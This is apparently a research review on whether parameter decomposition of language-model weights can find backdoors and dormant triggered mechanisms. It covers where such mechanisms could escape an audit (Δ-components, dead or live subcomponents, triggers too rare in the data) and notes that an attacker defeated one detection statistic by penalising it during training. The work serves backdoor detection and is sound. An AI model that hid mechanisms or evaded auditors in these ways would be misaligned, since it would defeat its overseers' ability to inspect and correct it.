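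If fine-tuning changed the model's tone as well as adding a backdoor, ordinary text would activate the change in tone, and the decomposition could then put that change in its own components, which singular vectors can't do. If the backdoor were the only dormant change and the active components were clean, an auditor could read the backdoor from the remainder.

Subtraction also removes anything the attacker didn't change, including any backdoor already in the base model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites research showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. When it does, ΔW may contain the link from the trigger to an existing ability but not the ability itself.

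No published work appears to have applied parameter decomposition to a weight difference. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) propose doing so with the adversarial method. They liken the method to a singular value decomposition that has more parts than the matrix's rank, with the parts chosen for their effects on the rest of the network. The method might therefore separate changes that WeightWatch blends, if the data activates them.

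*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) also leaves this application, which it calls "Parameter Diffing", for future work. Its decomposition method links each weight component to a feature in the activations, and the paper applies it to one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The components must reproduce the matrix's output on the data but need not sum to the original weights, so the decomposition can omit a dormant mechanism such as a backdoor, as can the gradient-based method of Chrisman and colleagues.

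The closest attempt is *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about a 13-billion-parameter model. It applied singular value decomposition to the weight difference but ran the adversarial method on the fine-tuned weights, stopping after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps. The adversarial decomposition therefore can't show which components fine-tuning added. The post also shows that the choice of base model matters. A later stage of training changed the weights 4 to 39 times as much as the first stage did, so an auditor who compared only the final model with the original might miss the first stage's changes.

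Goodfire's post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* starts with a decomposed language model and allows fine-tuning only to rescale existing subcomponents, so the weight difference is readable from the start. Training on about four German tokens was enough to destroy the model's ability to predict German by rescaling one subcomponent, with little damage to English. LoRA needed 32 tokens. The post calls this partly "cheating" because the original decomposition had already used German text. An attacker who trains the weights freely can ignore the restriction to rescaling and add a mechanism that the earlier decomposition doesn't contain.

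## Adversarial decomposition of a language model (May 2026)

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a decomposition of a whole language model, which makes it possible to study where the decomposition puts unused weights in a network trained on ordinary text. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and the decomposition used the same data.

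Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps the rank-one subcomponents, causal importance values and random masks of the stochastic method. It adds a search for the most damaging masks, a penalty on frequent use of a subcomponent, and a Δ-component for each weight matrix.

### Searching for damaging masks

Random masks can miss rare but severe errors. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that did much more damage than random ones. The 2026 method therefore runs such a search during training. Each mask is still m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the subcomponent's importance, but gradient ascent now chooses r. It moves each r slightly in the direction that increases the error and keeps it between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and importance values to reduce the error that the search found.

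The error is the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked model and the original model. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities for the next token, and it grows as the probabilities diverge.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce this prediction. Without adversarial masks in the search, they found a set of six. With these six fully on and random masks on the rest, the probability of "her" was 0.969, but adversarial masks on the rest reduced it to less than 0.0005. When they included adversarial masks in the search, the set grew to 150, and the worst masks reduced the probability only to 0.443. The six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words.

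An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, at random. Most of this noise cancels, so the total is usually around 0.1. An adversary could keep the 5,000 or so positive contributions and remove the others, for a total of about 5, even if the decomposition had no fault. To prevent this in tests, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use one value of r per subcomponent for a whole batch of texts, since the noise differs from text to text.

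The adversary varies only the masks and leaves the dataset's texts unchanged, whereas "adversarial" in machine learning often refers to a search for inputs that make a network fail. Even a long search over masks therefore can't reveal a mechanism whose input direction never occurs in the data, because no mask on that mechanism changes the output.

The adversary can do more when a closed gate keeps a mechanism dormant. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from a common word and −0.5 from each of ten other parts. The total is −4, so the neuron stays off. If the decomposition marks all ten parts as unimportant, random masks raise the total above zero only about once in 3,600 draws. The adversary could set all ten masks to zero, which would raise the total to 1 and expose the error.

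However, the adversary would have to find those masks by following gradients, and a ReLU has a gradient of zero when its input is negative. This language model uses GELU, a smoother function that dips to about −0.17 before it rises. GELU gives the adversary a gradient to follow, but the search could get stuck in the dip.

Bushnaq and colleagues also stopped using the earlier software's slightly negative masks because they made training unstable. Removing them largely eliminates both the false split of the 50-neuron network's output matrix and the tiny error that negative masks could cause at a closed gate. That error was one of the few signals that training could get from a dormant mechanism.

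### What the Δ-component holds

Each of the 24 decomposed weight matrices has its own Δ-component:

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Δ holds whatever the subcomponents leave out. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the pieces as summing "exactly to the original network", which is true only if Δ counts as one of the pieces.

A Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues define its causal importance as zero on every input because the model should never need it. During training, random and adversarial masks scale it like any other unimportant component. If Δ contains weights that matter on the Pile, these masks cause an error that training reduces. Since this is imperfect, the loss also includes a penalty on the squared size of Δ.

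If the masks worked perfectly, Δ would contain only weights that have no effect on the decomposition dataset. A dormant mechanism has no effect on that dataset, so only the size penalty would push it out of Δ.

In the published settings, the penalty on Δ averages its squared entries over about 28 million weights and multiplies the result by 10 million. A rank-one piece of Δ with singular value σ therefore adds about 0.35σ² to the loss. At σ = 1, this is more than the adversarial loss's total contribution of about 0.29 at the end of training. Moving the piece to a dead subcomponent would remove this penalty and add no other, because no loss penalises the size of subcomponents and the optimiser used no weight decay. The losses therefore favour moving dormant mechanisms out of Δ. In the targeted method of Vigouroux and Sharkey, weight decay has the opposite effect.

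Δ was still not zero at the end of training, when the size penalty accounted for about 24.0 of a total loss of 24.6. One possible reason is that some matrices had too few subcomponents. The query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gives to earlier ones, are 768 by 768. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of them 512 subcomponents, whose sum has rank at most 512. If one of these matrices has a higher rank, the remainder has to stay in Δ. The size penalty is lowest when that remainder consists of the directions that the matrix stretches least, so it could easily include a weak dormant mechanism in an attention layer.

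A dormant mechanism could end up in any of three places, or partly in each.

| Place | Pressure from the losses | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Δ-component | The size penalty favours moving it out | An undivided matrix, possibly of high rank |
| Dead subcomponent | None, if the sum stays the same | A piece that looks like spare capacity |
| Live subcomponent | None, if the extra weights have no effect on the data | A piece that already has an ordinary function |

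During the first 400 training steps, which use no data, no subcomponent is live or dead yet, so dormant weights can go into any of them. The data later determines which subcomponents stay active, and some of those will probably contain dormant weights.

An auditor can partly check Δ without data. Its largest singular value limits how strongly it can respond to any input of a given size, including a trigger. The paper's training recipe instead recommends raising the weight on the size penalty until the model works almost equally well without Δ. That comparison uses the dataset, so a dormant mechanism in Δ would not affect the result.

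### The decomposition in numbers

Bushnaq and colleagues started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average importance was above 0.000001, and the other 28,940 were dead. On average, about 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of the live ones, were active at each position in a text. Automatic labels cover the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often, so almost none of the dead ones have a label.

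The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents and the last has 3,472, but the second has only 848. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the second layer's decomposition is faulty. They also left the embedding matrix out of the decomposition. This matrix turns tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end, and it contains more than half of the model's parameters.

To test the subcomponents, they removed Δ and measured the remaining model's prediction loss on validation text. They also converted each loss into the share of pretraining compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

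| Weights in use | Validation loss | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks, without Δ | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows the effect of removing Δ alone. The loss rises by only 0.01, but a language model improves so slowly late in training that this is equivalent to training with over a sixth less compute.

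The small increase limits how much Δ can contribute, on average, to predictions on validation text, but not to predictions on other kinds of input. If Δ contained a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the validation text, removing the backdoor would not change the validation loss. Even a trigger that did appear could go unnoticed. If it affected one token in a million, and removing the backdoor raised the loss on that token by 10, the average loss would rise by 0.00001, a thousandth of the measured increase.

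The adversarial tests were less favourable. Each one started a new search on a batch of 128 validation texts.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2. The decomposition therefore withstands a short search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

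The adversary can scale down only what the decomposition marks as less than fully important, so these results show that some of this material still affects the model's output on ordinary text when scaled down in the right combination. This is a problem for an auditor who looks for dormant mechanisms by experimenting with masks, because strange output from an unusual combination of masks could come from either a hidden mechanism or an ordinary one that the decomposition has divided badly.

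Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents, the number active per position and the reconstruction quality all stayed about the same. They compared this with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Transcoders with larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. In one comparison, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one. For parameter decomposition, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest run and the largest, partly because subcomponents from different runs seldom resemble each other closely.

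The flat count is good evidence that the method doesn't create extra mechanisms to fill the available space, but it doesn't show whether extra space helps isolate dormant mechanisms. A subcomponent that contained only a dormant mechanism would count as dead, so the number of live subcomponents would stay flat whether or not the extra space helped.

### Separate mechanisms in one subcomponent

Limiting each piece to rank one doesn't guarantee that it contains a single mechanism, even when the data activates every mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the theoretical network of 64 circuits described earlier. It comes from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a 2025 forum post about networks that run exactly one of many small circuits at a time. The neurons in each layer form blocks, and each circuit uses a particular pair of them. The signal alternates between the two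 blocks from layer to layer, while a large negative bias keeps the other blocks inactive.

A simplified version with one neuron per block shows how circuits can fuse. Eight starting neurons and eight target neurons give 64 circuits. Circuit (i, j) multiplies the value of starting neuron i by a weight w_ij and adds the result to target neuron j, so its weight matrix has one nonzero entry and rank one. The eight circuits that start at neuron i together fill one column of the full matrix, and a matrix with only that column nonzero also has rank one.

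A decomposition can therefore use eight columns instead of 64 single entries. When circuit (1, 3) runs, the first column also sends values to the seven wrong targets, but the negative bias suppresses them. Each input needs one piece in either decomposition, so minimality favours neither.

The penalty on frequent use, s · log₂(1 + s) for each piece, favours separating the circuits. In a batch of 640 positions where each circuit runs ten times, the total penalty is about 2,210 for the 64 single entries and about 4,060 for the eight columns.

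Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of fusion in language models as well. Some subcomponents seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly against it. Some mixtures remain in the published decomposition despite the penalty. For example, one subcomponent that helps predict "her" after "princess" is active on female names and text about women, but also in scientific contexts.

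The same network shows how a dormant circuit could become part of a live subcomponent. Suppose the dataset never activates circuit (1, 8). A decomposition can put w₁₈ in the same subcomponent as w₁₁, because both entries are in the first column and the combined subcomponent still has rank one. Whenever circuit (1, 1) runs, the subcomponent also sends a value to target 8, but the bias silences it. The frequency penalty is the same as for w₁₁ alone, because circuit (1, 8) is never in use.

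An adversary could expose the extra weight by removing the bias on target 8, unless a single rank-one piece carries the bias to all seven wrong targets. The network needs that piece to suppress the other six, so the piece has an importance of 1 and the adversary cannot remove it. An auditor who looked at the inputs that activate the piece would see only examples of circuit (1, 1).

### Predicting behaviour on other data

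Bushnaq and colleagues argue that describing a network in terms of its weights should help predict its behavior on data unlike the data used to study it. Transcoders replace part of a network with a different kind of function, which may match the original on familiar data but diverge from it elsewhere. Parameter components are the network's own weights in different coordinates, and any combination of them is a set of weights that the original architecture could have.

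The paper gives some evidence for this. In one test, the researchers replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders and then, separately, with the subcomponents marked as important. Among transcoders trained on the model's original activations, the best raised the loss by only 0.18 when given those activations. When given activations altered by earlier replacements, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The subcomponents raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. They therefore work much better than these transcoders on altered activations, but the texts in this test all came from the Pile.

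Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", which makes a surprised face. The edit worked as they had predicted. It disturbed the model's output across the dataset less than fine-tuning with LoRA on 10 examples did, but more than LoRA on 947 examples. They acknowledge that they picked a task with unusually clean subcomponents. The edit is good evidence that they understood what this subcomponent does on data that activates it.

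Neither result bears directly on a hidden trigger. The pieces, including Δ, add up to the original network. To explain or predict a behaviour, an analyst relies on the importance network to identify which pieces matter. This network is a transformer that, judging by its published dimensions, has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it analyses. It takes in activations from the whole model at once and was trained only on the Pile, so its importance estimates for a triggered input would be extrapolations.

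In the paper's limitations section, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers could save compute by decomposing a model on a narrow subset of its data, but note that this would not reveal all of the model's subcomponents. By the same reasoning, decomposing a model on even a broad dataset would miss subcomponents that activate only on a trigger the dataset lacks.

Goodfire says in its summary that it is confident that pieces with the required properties reflect real computational structure. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they discuss the variation between random seeds and suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, different decompositions could all describe the model correctly on the Pile and still put dormant weights in different places.

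Weights can also suggest a function they don't have. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters can be rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection is a side effect of representing thousands of tokens in 256 dimensions, and other parts of the network normally outweigh it.

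An auditor who read only the weights might mistake this connection for a hidden rule. The researchers identify such connections by their "effectiveness", the average effect of a connection on the model's output over the training data. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raises the loss by only 0.01 and leaves a network that may be easier to interpret. But on data without the trigger, a backdoor's connections would also have almost no effect, so this filter could remove them too.

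## Rare mechanisms and the choice of data (2026)

A mechanism can be hard to isolate even if the data activates it, because a few uses among billions of tokens have little effect on the losses. The choice of data matters because it determines both which mechanisms appear and how often.

### Counting appearances

Suppose a network uses a mechanism on a fraction f of tokens. A decomposition that gives the mechanism its own part, instead of spreading it over two, saves one active part on each of those tokens, or f active parts per token on average. If f is one in a billion, the saving is a billionth of a part per token, in a decomposition that uses about 205 parts per token.

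The earlier formula for the chance of missing a rare trigger, e^(−fn) for n independently drawn tokens, also applies here. If f is one in a billion, a sample of a billion tokens misses the mechanism 37% of the time, and a sample of 100 million misses it 90% of the time.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their 2026 decomposition for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long. That makes about 13.1 billion tokens, which would almost certainly activate the mechanism, but only about 13 times.

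| Share of tokens that use the mechanism | Expected uses in 13.1 billion tokens | Average frequency | Would its own part count as live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 million | 3 per batch | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 13,000 | Once in 31 batches | Borderline |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,300 | Once in 305 batches | No |
| 1 in 1 billion | 13 | Once in 30,500 batches | No |

The last column uses the paper's threshold, an average causal importance of one in a million. A subcomponent that is fully important on one token in ten million falls below it, even if it isolates its mechanism perfectly. Lowering the threshold would not easily solve this, because subcomponents often have very small activations that mean nothing, as Bushnaq and colleagues note.

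An analyst would also struggle to collect examples. The automatic labelling procedure uses up to 30 example texts per subcomponent. For a mechanism used on one token in a billion, finding 30 uses would take about 30 billion tokens, more than twice the number used in the whole training run.

Thirteen uses also provide a weak training signal. If the decomposition needs one extra part at a single token, the two minimality penalties add about 0.000000009 to the loss for that batch, while the adversarial loss contributes about 0.29. The optimiser, a version of Adam, can enlarge the steps for weights that rarely receive a gradient, so the penalties may have more effect than this comparison suggests. The reconstruction losses give a stronger signal, but the decomposition can satisfy them by marking both parts as important, which preserves the mechanism without separating it.

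The formula also underestimates the chance of missing a mechanism when its uses come in clusters. A backdoor that switches the output to French stays in use for the rest of the text. If each triggered text contains 100 tokens that use the backdoor, a rate of one such token per billion means one triggered text per 100 billion tokens. A run of 13.1 billion tokens would then have an 88% chance of including no triggered text.

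Parameter decomposition is more likely to find mechanisms that the model learned from the same data. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on about 52 billion tokens, four times as many as they used for the decomposition. Something that came up once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 52 times in training, and a model this small may not learn a separate mechanism from so few examples. An auditor has more reason to worry about mechanisms learned from other data, such as a later stage of training or a poisoned dataset.

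### How often would deception appear?

A reader raised a related concern in the comments on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post that announced the adversarial method. The reader thought that the method relied on each component mattering for only a small share of tokens, but that the most important circuits are useful on many. The reader guessed that a model might use circuits such as those for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, or for reasoning about how to steer a story towards a happy ending, on about one token in 10,000 of pretraining text, rather than one in 10 million. If the same circuits drove dangerous deception in a finished model, they would be active much more often in post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

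Both figures are guesses. Such a circuit would have activated over a million times during the 2026 decomposition if the rate were one in 10,000, but only about 1,300 times if it were one in 10 million. At the lower rate, the decomposition would probably have counted the circuit's subcomponents as dead.

One of the developers responded to the worry about circuits that are in use too often by saying that the method can find them, and gave the example of attention to the previous token. Two subcomponents capture it, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, and the model uses both on nearly every token. But the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use at every position. The developer did not know whether it could currently separate two circuits that were both active on a large share of tokens. In theory it should, because separating them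 would lower the loss, unless the model always used them together.

Suppose a network uses each of two mechanisms independently on a fraction f of tokens. A clean decomposition has one part for each mechanism, while a mixed one needs both its parts whenever either mechanism is in use. The clean one therefore uses one fewer part when exactly one mechanism is in use, which happens on a fraction 2f(1 − f) of tokens. This fraction approaches zero as the mechanisms become dormant.

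The saving is largest when f is ½, at half a part per token. It is only 0.0002 when f is one in 10,000 or when the mechanisms are in use on all but one token in 10,000, and it is zero at f = 0 and f = 1. Minimality can't separate two mechanisms that are always active, or two that are dormant, because neither is ever active without the other in the data.

### Decomposing on later data

The reader's argument suggests decomposing an assistant on its own conversations and task transcripts as well as on web text. If that raised a circuit's frequency from one token in 10 million to one in 10,000, the same amount of training would include a thousand times as many uses of the circuit.

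How much this helps depends on what post-training does. Goodfire's post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* mentions a common speculation that post-training mostly amplifies or suppresses behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. If so, pretraining text already activates most of the relevant mechanisms, and post-training data mainly activates some of them often enough for the decomposition to separate them. A mechanism that post-training creates may be active only on post-training data.

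Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each training update in terms of a model's existing subcomponents, to see whether the update rescales them, modifies them or creates something new. They have not tested this. A developer who did it during post-training would have an advantage over an outside auditor, because the developer would have the relevant examples at hand when a mechanism formed, including the trigger if someone had poisoned the data.

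Later data doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. If a model misbehaves only under a condition its developers never test, the mechanism can stay inactive through thousands of hours of ordinary conversations. Work on the Gaperon models suggests that even data about the same subject may not be enough.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines the French trigger that the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon learned during pretraining. Simple classifiers that read a text's language from the model's activations still identified triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. The model carries the trigger's signal in directions that it doesn't ordinarily use to process language identity. Antoun and colleagues, however, cite evidence from three sizes of Gaperon that the triggers use existing language components. Both findings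 can be true if the signal takes a separate route to the components that ordinarily handle French. In that case, adding more French text would not help to isolate the route.

Searching for the missing input can fail even in small networks. *naturally learned behaviors in deep mlps resist detection by*, a LessWrong post, describes networks trained to recognise 16 secret strings of 34 to 64 binary digits. When training included near misses of the secrets as negative examples, several search methods recovered almost none of the 16 from three-layer networks. A transformer trained to predict the strings from the weights did slightly better, and on 64-digit secrets its top 16 guesses included 1.82 of the 16 on average. Broadening a dataset at random is a weaker strategy than any of these, because nothing directs it towards the secrets.

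An auditor can sometimes extract the missing examples from the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with certain backdoors tend to memorise their poisoning data, so prompting can recover pieces of it. They built a scanner that reconstructs triggers from this leaked data and from unusual patterns in the outputs and attention of triggered models. An auditor could add the recovered text to the decomposition dataset, which would then activate the mechanism.

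Khilar's weight statistic could also provide a starting point. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. Khilar finds it plausible that training on one trigger makes close variants work, so an auditor with one token might not need the exact phrase. But an attacker who penalised the statistic during training defeated it in all eight models tested, without weakening the backdoor.

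### Narrowing the data on purpose

An auditor who has a trigger, or suspects a particular kind of input, doesn't need to decompose everything the model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey designed targeted parameter decomposition for such cases, in a paper accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop. The method looks for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs, the target data, and leaves the rest of each weight matrix in one high-rank piece.

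To avoid the arbitrary weights that narrow data produced in the pentagon network, targeted decomposition runs a second stream of data, drawn from the model's original training distribution. On both streams it replaces each matrix W with

W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where Δ = W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ

The masks mᵢ and m_Δ scale the pieces, as in the earlier methods, but the two streams treat Δ differently.

| | Target data | Other data |
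|---|---|---|
| Mask on Δ | Anywhere from 0 to 1, chosen to cause the most error | Always 1 |
| Masks on subcomponents | Between importance and 1, chosen to cause the most error | Between importance and 1, chosen at random |
| Penalty on active subcomponents | Yes | Yes, at twice the weight |

The method also uses some random masks on the target data. Each training step takes one batch from each stream and adds their gradients.

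The two streams determine what ends up in Δ. If Δ contains a mechanism that the target data uses, the adversary can remove it and cause an error, so training moves the mechanism into subcomponents. If a subcomponent contains a mechanism that only the other data uses, the subcomponent has to be active on that data, which is penalized. Moving the mechanism into Δ avoids the penalty, because Δ is always on for the other data and doesn't count as an active part.

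This procedure recovered the mechanisms for the chosen features in the toy networks described earlier, with fewer subcomponents and less training than a full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied it to the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full.

The larger of their two targets was CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. They removed comments from the CSS so that the method wouldn't pick up mechanisms for ordinary English. The decomposition found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 live ones in the full version, and took about 7% as much computation. About 90 subcomponents were active at each position.

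The researchers tested whether these contained the model's ability to write CSS by running a model made only of them. Its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other kind of text they tried. It mostly predicted "the" on English and "count" on Python.

Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also help with other text, so deleting all of them would harm predictions on more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

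The decomposition may not contain every CSS mechanism. The researchers repeated their test for missing duplicates and found some preliminary evidence of such duplicates in the Δ-components. An auditor who deleted the subcomponents for a hidden behaviour might therefore leave a working copy in the model.

### Reproducibility and a trigger-like test

The other target was the numpy and pandas prompts, which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds found very similar subcomponents, especially in their reading directions. Writing directions in the query and key matrices agreed less. The results were more consistent than those of the full decomposition of the same model, but two short prompts also leave much less room for runs to differ.

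Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model on each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one separate run. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run and 32 both. This is good evidence that adding a second prompt mostly adds mechanisms instead of rearranging the ones already found.

The same prompts provided a test similar to removing a backdoor, because a specific phrase leads to a specific output. In a 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the prompts. Deleting these prompt-specific subcomponents completely suppressed the chosen completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01.

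The researchers then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer and one in a feed-forward layer. Afterward, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in natural code, but still used both abbreviations normally in unrelated contexts. The training losses don't reward successful swaps, so the result is stronger evidence than accurate reconstruction that the subcomponents contain the real association. The researchers tried only these two pairs.

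If a backdoor works like this association, an auditor who had the trigger could probably isolate and remove it. But the association is simple, and numpy imports are common in the model's training data. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the association a relatively easy target.

If the data doesn't include the trigger, a hidden mechanism stays in Δ by design and isn't separated from the other mechanisms there. After the CSS run, Δ contains most of what the model uses for English and Python, so a backdoor there would be one mechanism among thousands.

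Some of the backdoor's weights could also remain in active subcomponents. The second stream removes weights that disturb other data, but it has no effect along directions that neither stream contains. Weight decay doesn't reliably remove the leftover weights either, because the method reduces a subcomponent's decay according to its highest importance in the batch. A subcomponent that is fully important anywhere in the batch gets no decay. Deleting Δ might therefore remove only part of the backdoor.

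### Planted behaviours in language models

The most direct test would be to plant a triggered behaviour in a language model and decompose the weights twice, once with trigger examples in the data and once without. No such experiment appears to have been published. The numpy and pandas runs vary the target data in a similar way, but both associations also occur in the ordinary text of the second stream.

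*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a design that researchers could adapt. It compares a clean model with a poisoned one, each on inputs with and without the trigger. For each combination, it measures a margin, which is the model's score for the attacker's answer minus its score for the original answer. Suppose the margins are as follows.

| | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
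|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −4 | −3 |
| Poisoned model | −3.5 | 5 |

The trigger alone raises the margin by 1, and the poisoned weights alone raise it by 0.5. Together they raise it by 9, so 7.5 comes from their interaction, which is the backdoor. The study then uses sparse autoencoders to trace these effects to features in the activations.

Researchers could instead use parameter decomposition to look for the smallest group of subcomponents whose removal eliminates the interaction without changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. They would train one decomposition with triggered prompts and one without, then score both on triggered prompts. If the calculations from the published losses are right, the decomposition trained without triggers should still produce the backdoor when all its pieces, including Δ, run together. However, the group that must be removed to eliminate the backdoor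 should be larger than in the other decomposition, do more damage when removed, or vary more from seed to seed. Further runs with 13, 1,300 and 1.3 million uses of the trigger would show how many are enough.

Suitable models already exist. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, introduces a benchmark of many language models backdoored in various ways. The four-layer model would be easier to start with, since Bushnaq and colleagues have published their code and the settings for a full decomposition.

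How researchers plant the behaviour could affect the result. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that models fine-tuned on a narrow subject carry unusually obvious traces of it, probably because of overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces. A decomposition might therefore isolate a backdoor planted by narrow fine-tuning but fail on one that formed during broad training, as in Gaperon.

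Even the run with trigger examples might not find the whole mechanism. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found that no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. If several layers can each detect the trigger, a decomposition could leave some of those detectors out of its active parts, as happened with the duplicates in the number-copying transformer.
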